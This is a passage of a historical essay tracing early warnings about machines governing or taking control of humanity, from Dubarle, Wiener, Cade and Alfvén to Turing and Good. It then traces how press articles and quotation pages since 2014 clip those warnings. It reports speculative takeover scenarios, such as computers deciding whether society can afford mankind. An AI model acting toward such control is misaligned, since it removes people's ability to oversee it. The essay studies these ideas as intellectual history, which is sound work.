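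Wiener translated about a third of the review in the revised edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954), his popular book on cybernetics, so Dubarle's argument was available in English from one of the four standard authors. The translation is loose, but only one change does much harm. Dubarle has the machine consider the measures a government could take, while Wiener has it consider "the quantities which it is possible to measure", which turns a machine for choosing policies into one that merely forecasts. Dubarle says that existing computers work by deterministic reasoning, but Wiener's sentence can be read as saying that they reason by probabilities. Dubarle also jokes that lovers of the "meilleur des mondes", the French title of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, have plenty to dream about, and Wiener's "the best of worlds" loses the reference.

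Wiener's comment on Dubarle matters more than his translation. He writes that Dubarle's machine is far too crude to pose "any danger that it may achieve autonomous control over humanity". The real danger, he says, is that some people will use such machines to control the rest. He says he is underlining Butler's warning, but then tells readers not to take Butler's foresight too seriously, because nobody in Butler's time understood automata. A few pages later he compares literal-minded machines to the charm in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", which grants a father's wish for money through compensation for his son's death. Writers on AI risk quote Wiener's 1960 version of this fear, but their accounts of him largely leave out his fear that people will use machines to control others.

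Dubarle soon became less alarmed. Triclot reports that Dubarle wrote in the journal *Esprit* in September 1950 that the means for scientific government barely existed yet and that there was time to think about it. In the same issue, the editor, Albert Béguin, drew on Dubarle's original article to attack technocrats.

Dubarle is still quoted by critics of the state. *The Cybernetic Hypothesis*, a radical essay by the French collective Tiqqun, opens with his sentence about the governing machine. Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted his article to protest the codes that people had to scan to enter public places in 2021.

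### Two books of 1966 and an article of 1974

Cade and Alfvén both published in the year after Good's monograph. Most readers know Cade's argument only from the timeline that Muehlhauser posted as lukeprog. Cade supposes that building a machine of superhuman intelligence would take a major national effort, and that a country that had built one would want its advice on national policy. The government would then face what he calls an "awful dilemma", because restricting the machine's information would make its advice worse, while leaving it unrestricted would virtually hand over the country. But a country led by such a machine would soon dominate the others, so every major nation would have to accept "mechanical ministers" or submit to a rival that had done so. Cade expects this to end in a single dictatorship over the whole Earth.

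The first half of the dilemma anticipates, by 27 years, Vinge's objection to building safety rules into machines, though Cade applied it to governments. Cade's wording is hard to check because Muehlhauser left him out of the reference list and a search for the original text found nothing.

*The Tale of the Big Computer* (Alfvén, 1966), published four years before Alfvén won the Nobel Prize in physics, is narrated by a historian of the far future who may be a computer. The historian uses an invented "Sociological Complexity Theorem" to explain why people gave up governing themselves. A three-day weather forecast is useless if it takes more than three days to calculate. In the same way, a society that keeps inventing things changes faster than human brains can study it, so every reform is out of date when it takes effect. Adding more brains doesn't help, because people communicate too slowly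 by speech and writing. Dubarle had thought that the changing rules of human affairs might defeat the governing machine, but Alfvén's historian argues that they are why only machines can govern.

People follow the computers' advice, then their commands. Human lust for power causes a disaster, after which the computers learn to maintain and reproduce themselves. By the end, the historian asks "whether our society can afford mankind". He expects the computers to keep a few people, as people kept a few horses after the invention of the engine, and he looks forward to the decision with complete confidence. Kaczynski's account of drift into dependence, written 29 years later, describes a similar sequence without the humor.

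Lukasiewicz's 1974 article "The Ignorance Explosion" contains the sentence about survival that echoes Good. It also adds his own remark that a merely intelligent person is unlikely to predict what such a device would do, though "the temptation to speculate seems irresistible". That idea is close to what Vinge called the singularity nineteen years later.

### Testing the explanations

The table sets the six beside the four standard authors. The last column covers two compilers, Vinge's 1993 essay and Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline.

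| Author | Fiction or satire? | Written in English? | Known for work on computing? | In a compiler? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliot | Yes | Yes | No | Neither |
| Čapek | Yes | No | No | Timeline |
| Dubarle | No | No | No | Neither |
| Cade | No | Yes | No | Timeline |
| Alfvén | Yes | No | No | Vinge |
| Lukasiewicz | No | Yes | No | Timeline |
| Butler | Yes | Yes | No | Timeline |
| Turing | No | Yes | Yes | Timeline |
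| Wiener | No | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Good | No | Yes | Yes | Both |

Writing fiction doesn't explain much about why some authors were forgotten. Half of the forgotten authors wrote it, but so did Butler, who wrote about machines in a satirical novel and a comic letter. Nor was a publication's respectability or strangeness enough to decide whether an author was remembered. Good's paragraph appeared in a technical annual that few members of the public would have read.

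Language looks like a more promising explanation, but it does not seem to account for these six omissions. Eliot, Cade and Lukasiewicz wrote in English, as all four standard authors did, and the other three were available in translation. English readers could find a passage of Dubarle in Wiener. They had Alfvén's book by 1968, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Johannesson, Olof*, though its three different titles in two years probably hurt its reception. Language may still have excluded other authors, since anyone who was never translated would be missing from this sample too.

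Alfvén's pseudonym, Olof Johannesson, doesn't explain his omission well either. Triple Canopy's *The Tale of the Big Computer* recounts that one critic suspected a computer had produced the author, but within weeks anyone in Sweden could know who he was. Swedes have not forgotten the book. Håkan Soold, writing for the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, describes a new opera based on it, with seventeen performances planned.

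A memorable sentence helps a warning get quoted, but several of the six omitted thinkers wrote one. Eliot's line about a silence with nobody to enjoy it is as quotable as anything in Good. Cade is the exception, because his dilemma takes a paragraph to set up. Writers who quote Eliot or Alfvén have to explain that the speaker is a comic figure. The same is true of Butler, but writers who quote him usually leave this out.

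The weakest explanation for why these six thinkers were left out is that the compilers didn't list them. Four of the six appear in Vinge's list or Muehlhauser's timeline, but this brought them little later attention. Wiener appears in neither, yet Bostrom quoted him two years after the timeline and Russell made him central to *Human Compatible*.

Fame in computing fits best. Three of the standard four had it, and none of the six did. Butler did not, but Turing and Wiener both referred to him, so he could benefit from their standing. Von Neumann is an exception because he is one of the most famous figures in computing but not one of the standard four. In lectures of December 1949, he said that above a critical size the building of automata by automata "can become explosive", with each producing others more complex than itself. Muehlhauser thought this came very close to Good's idea. Writers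 who do cite von Neumann often use Ulam's recollection of a conversation instead of these lectures.

Fame doesn't explain Dubarle's absence either. Wiener vouched for him at greater length than for Butler, and Dubarle wrote before Turing's radio talks, Wiener's *Science* article and Good's monograph. But as Wiener himself noted, Dubarle's machine is dangerous because of the people who own it. That is the most likely reason for his absence, since it doesn't help a writer show that machines may escape everybody's control. Cade falls between these two dangers, since his machines end up in charge, but only because governments fear one another.

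These reasons are guesses made in hindsight from six cases, and they probably worked together. Eliot and Čapek were also at a disadvantage because they wrote after Butler. When somebody reposted Eliot's chapter on a forum, one reader thought it mostly echoed and expanded on *Erewhon*, though another found it more specific than the *Erewhon* he remembered.

### Longer lists and the case for a short one

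Historians have less reason to be selective. Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020) and Émile Torres's *Human Extinction* (2023) are histories of the idea that humanity might die out, and they cover machines as one possible cause among many. Small came to Eliot through Victorian literature, and Triclot came to Dubarle through the history of French computing. Specialists also miss people, and Triclot notes that two leading histories of how governments and offices handled information don't mention Dubarle because he falls outside the periods or countries they cover.

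Someone writing a book about AI risk can fairly answer that it isn't a history. Russell, for example, listed experts to answer a charge of ignorance, and neither a friar nor Butler would have helped him do that. When Wei Dai questioned the value of Muehlhauser's timeline, another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, suggested that it could at least show casual readers that such publications go back many decades. A book can make that point nearly as well with four dates as with fourteen.

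The standard passages work as epigraphs, but they work less well as evidence of who thought of something first or what early thinkers feared. Dubarle in 1948, Wiener in 1954 and Cade in 1966 were also afraid of what governments would do with machines. Readers who know only the standard passages will suppose that the early fear was of machines taking power from everybody.

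## Clipped warnings in the press and on quotation pages, 2014 to 2026

In 1954 Wiener distinguished two fears, that people would use machines to control others and that nobody would control the machines. In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, writing with Stuart Russell, put both into one sentence of *Stephen Hawking*, an article in The Independent. They wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all".

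*Transcendence*, a new Hollywood film about AI, prompted the four to write, and they wanted readers not to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction. They credit Good with realising in 1965 that such machines could keep improving their own design, which would trigger what Vinge called a singularity. They do not quote Good's passage, and they call an explosive transition "possible" where he had called it unquestionable.

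The most widely repeated line from the 2014 article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek is their own. They write that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but that it "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". The line may have come from Russell, who had told a London audience much the same in 2013. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2014) guessed on his blog that Tegmark wrote the article, because an earlier piece by Tegmark was very similar in content and style. Both could be true, with Russell supplying the line and Tegmark writing the text. The article mentions Good in the next paragraph but does not connect his "last invention" with its own warning about the last event in human history.

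### Four authors become one

The newspaper's own headline names only Hawking and puts quotation marks around a question, "are we taking AI seriously enough?", that is not in the article. The line beneath it credits "a group of leading scientists". The note on the authors also lists Hawking first, but only because it is in alphabetical order.

Other outlets followed the headline. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* names all four authors in its text, but its headline names only Hawking and wrongly presents Siri as the danger. The four had mentioned Siri, Apple's voice assistant, as one of several recent achievements that would probably pale beside what was coming.

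In *Why Limitless Technology Could Be A Disaster*, Asaro posted the announcement of an online discussion in which he took part. According to the announcement, "Steven Hawking" warns that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and "may also be our last". The announcement omits the "unless" clause, though the next sentence is a question about how we can prepare before it is too late. Tegmark was also a guest. The announcement introduces him as an author and the founder of the Future of Life Institute, but does not mention that he helped write the warning.

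In *Mocking AI Panic*, Proudfoot names all four but also ends the quotation at "the last". She may not have cut the clause that follows, because she cites *The Huffington Post*, which had run a nearly identical article that may have lacked it. Online articles can also change after people copy them. Haggstrom's extract from *The Independent* has "Future Life Institute", while the newspaper's page now has "Future of Life Institute", so either he dropped a word or the newspaper later added one.

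Cut The SaaS's *AI Quotes* includes a Hawking quotation joined from two sources, which has him predicting that AI "could spell the end of the human race… or be the biggest event" in history. The first half comes from a BBC interview he gave in December 2014, and the second from the article he wrote with three others. In the article, success would be the biggest event in history whether it turned out well or badly, but the added "or" makes it the good alternative to extinction.

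### Turing's remark in a contest

In November 2015 *The New Yorker* published "The Doomsday Invention", Raffi Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, announced it as an article about him, his book and the institute's research. In 2022 someone cited the profile in a contest for short AI-safety arguments on the Effective Altruism Forum.

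According to the entrant, Turing argued in 1951 that computers would probably exceed their inventors' intellectual capacity at some point, and that "therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". A link to the profile follows, labelled "partial source".

Every quoted word is Turing's, but the quotation omits "At some stage" from the start of his sentence and the reference to *Erewhon* from the end. The entrant's own "at some point" looks like a replacement for "At some stage", but it refers to when machines would outstrip us, not to when they would take control, which Turing had left undated.

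"Partial" could mean that the profile supplied the quotation, the year or only the general idea, so the label doesn't show who shortened the sentence.

The entrant then adds that whether control by machines would be good or bad depends on whether the machines are benevolent towards us. Most people who quote Turing leave this point out. Turing didn't say it, but it is closer to his attitude than an outright warning would be.

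### The same clip on several pages

A longer version of Turing's remark circulates on quotation pages. It begins at "It seems probable", has an ellipsis after "our feeble powers", continues with "They would be able to converse with each other", and stops at "take control". The earliest dated copy found is in a list of Turing's sayings that KGB Report (2014) published on 23 June, his birthday. That was seventeen months before the *New Yorker* profile, so the longer version cannot have come from the profile.

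Quotewise has the same version, and so does a preview copy of the quotations page of PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. All three also have a comma after "therefore" that is missing from the printed talk. Quote Project has the same ellipsis and the same capital letter in "They". Several people are unlikely to have independently added the comma, put the ellipsis in the same place and started a new sentence at "They", so these copies almost certainly descend from a single shortened text.

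The ellipsis removes Turing's remark that there would be "no question of the machines dying", and with it the noun "They" stood for. In the clipped version, "our feeble powers… They would be able to converse", the pronoun grammatically refers to "our feeble powers".

KGB Report's list puts the remark between two quotations from the 1950 *Mind* paper, so a reader checking it would naturally look in the wrong text. PauseAI's page credits the National Portrait Gallery for Turing's photograph but gives no source for his words.

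PauseAI's home page cuts Turing's remark to "... we should have to expect the machines to take control" and describes him as "Inventor of the modern computer". The page calls the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton a Nobel Prize winner, so this version dates from October 2024 or later. Turing's remark appears between Hawking on the end of the human race and Russell on losing control over machines, so it reads only as a warning. Three dots mark the cut at the beginning, but the quotation ends with a full stop, so readers can't see that the end was cut too.

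Another version appears in a press article from before the 2020 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, Information Age's *Alan Turing’s nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence*. The journalist Michael Baxter writes that Turing said, "at a talk in 1951", that "At some stage, therefore, we should have to expect the machines to take control." That could be either of the 1951 talks. Just before this, Turing's nephew, Sir John Dermot Turing, dismisses the idea that people could simply pull out the plug, so a reader might well look for the remark in the Third Programme talk, where Turing discusses switching off the power. It isn't in that talk. Baxter does give the title and year for the next quotation, which is from the *Mind* paper.

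Baxter's article opens with Turing's 1949 statement to *The Times* that a machine might enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compute on equal terms". Turing's word was "compete". The misprint reads smoothly but removes his point that machines would be our rivals, so finding it elsewhere would be good evidence of a shared source.

The article also contains a mistake about Good. Russell and Norvig quote his whole warning, with the docility proviso, in the section on risk in the third edition of their textbook. Sir John, who was worried that students learn nothing about the danger, overlooked this passage by his uncle's colleague. According to Baxter, he complained that the section "simply quotes Isaac Asimov" and his laws of robotics.

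Proudfoot combines the two 1951 talks more directly in one passage of *Mocking AI Panic*, though she keeps their words apart elsewhere in it. She gives Turing's thousand-year time scale from the Third Programme talk, then quotes the '51 Society talk: "And then, he said, 'we should have to expect the machines to take control.'" Her "And then" makes Turing appear to predict that machines would take control within a thousand years, a date he never gave for it.

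| Copy of Turing's remark | Where it starts | Keeps "At some stage"? | Keeps *Erewhon*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGB Report | "It seems probable" | Yes | No |
| Quotewise, short entry | "It seems probable" | Yes | No |
| Information Age | "At some stage" | Yes | No |
| 2022 contest entry | "therefore" | No | No |
| *Mocking AI Panic* | "we should" | No | Only in a separate passage |
| PauseAI, home page | "we should" | No | No |
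| Quotewise, long entry | "It is probable though" | Yes | Yes |

Quotewise appears twice because the site also has the whole passage, from the intellectuals' mistake to *Erewhon*, in the wording of the 2004 printing. The best of the quotation pages is *Turing Quotes*, from King's College, Cambridge, which keeps Turing's papers. It gives an archive number, and even the number of the scanned image, after a quotation. One entry, some verses about "hyperboloids of wondrous light", has a note that Turing may have written them as a spoof of the astronomer Arthur Eddington or may have been quoting him.

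These examples say little about newspapers since 2023, when AI became daily news and reporters had many more occasions to quote Turing.

### Good's sentence on quotation pages

The page at organism.earth suggests that at least one person who cut Good's sentence short had access to most of the monograph. The page ends the sentence at "need ever make", leaving out the proviso, but it also quotes lines from deep in the technical part, on "ultraparallel" machines and the physical representation of meaning. It gives Good's prediction for the twentieth century with the reason that Vinge had cut, and adds the next sentence, that the explosion will "transform society in an unimaginable way".

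History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* cuts Good's sentence at the same place. It gives the title, volume, year and first page of the monograph, and this exact reference makes the shortened sentence look more reliable than it is.

A copy of Wikiquote's *I. J. Good* also has the full stop, but gives no source for the passage on the intelligence explosion. The entry above it is from a book by Good and includes the publisher and year. The entry below it, on the IQ needed for a degree in statistics, is marked as a paraphrase of something Good said in a bar in Blacksburg, Virginia, in about 1976. A personal web page puts the IQ entry in quotation marks and leaves out the word "paraphrased", which presents somebody's recollection as Good's exact words.

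Quote Project explains the passage as meaning that the machine would be "the final invention humanity would ever need to make". It also suggests quoting the passage at a technology conference to highlight AI's "transformative potential", which is reasonable for the sentence without its proviso.

Some quotation pages reproduce Good's words without naming him. Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes* includes the passage, with the proviso, as a line from Bostrom's book, and Goodreads' *Master's Quotes*, one reader's personal collection, lists Nick Bostrom as the author. Bostrom names Good in his lead-in, as Bookmate's text shows, but a reader who copies only the indented block omits the credit, and Goodreads files the quotation under the book it came from. Turing's remark about infallible machines came to be credited to Dyson on Goodreads, probably in the same way.

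Sceptics cut Good's words too. SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good*, on a site that collects failed predictions about AI, quotes him as thinking it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. It leaves out the rest of his prediction, that the machine would be the last invention people need make because it would lead to an intelligence explosion, and marks the case as closed. The cut is fair, because the site is testing the date and the quotation keeps Good's hedge. But "more probable than not" allows nearly an even chance of being wrong, so one failure proves little about Good's judgement.

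Later quotations do not always repeat a cut, and people sometimes restore the missing words. The reader who noticed the proviso in Muehlhauser's 2011 post had not found it on Wikipedia. Knowledge (XXG), a scrambled copy of Wikipedia's article on Good, has the proviso and both sentences about science fiction, with an ellipsis in place of Good's bracketed references. At least one Wikipedia page therefore now has what the reader missed, though he may have looked at a different article. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, reviewing Bostrom in Scientific American in 2015, also kept the proviso and replaced the references with an ellipsis. Few people mark that omission, so he may have taken the passage from Wikipedia.

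### Why the last clause goes

The cuts save very little space, so lack of space probably doesn't explain them. Good's proviso has sixteen words, Turing's reference to *Erewhon* has ten, and the "unless" clause of 2014 has eight. All three come at the end of a sentence, after a comma and a complete main clause. Anyone quoting the sentence can replace such an ending with a full stop and readers will see nothing wrong, whereas a cut in the middle has to be repaired or marked with an ellipsis.

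Writers who want a famous name make a different kind of error. They have credited Hawking alone with an article by four people and called Turing the inventor of the modern computer, which had several inventors. They also introduce less famous authors by their connection to more famous ones. Bostrom introduced Good as a member of Turing's code-breaking team, and an entrant in the 2022 contest introduced Good in nearly the same way.

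Some entrants in that contest said they were writing for policymakers. One of them recommended the 2014 sentence about who controls AI and whether anybody can, quoted it exactly, and named all four authors. The sentence was probably quoted in full because it is short and has no condition at the end that could be dropped.

The entry on Good, addressed to "policy makers and tech executives", dates the monograph to 1966 and quotes the famous paragraph through to the advice about taking science fiction seriously, without the bracketed references. The entrant then says that Good worried about losing control of the machine, and that "History has proven him right", because far more people now share the worry. As evidence, the entry quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, on how few of his colleagues still roll their eyes at the idea of human-level AI.

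The explanation is weaker than the quotation, since a worry doesn't become correct by becoming common. But the entrant expected some readers to find the text too long and offered two shorter versions. Both keep the whole quotation and cut the explanation, so they are more accurate than the long version.
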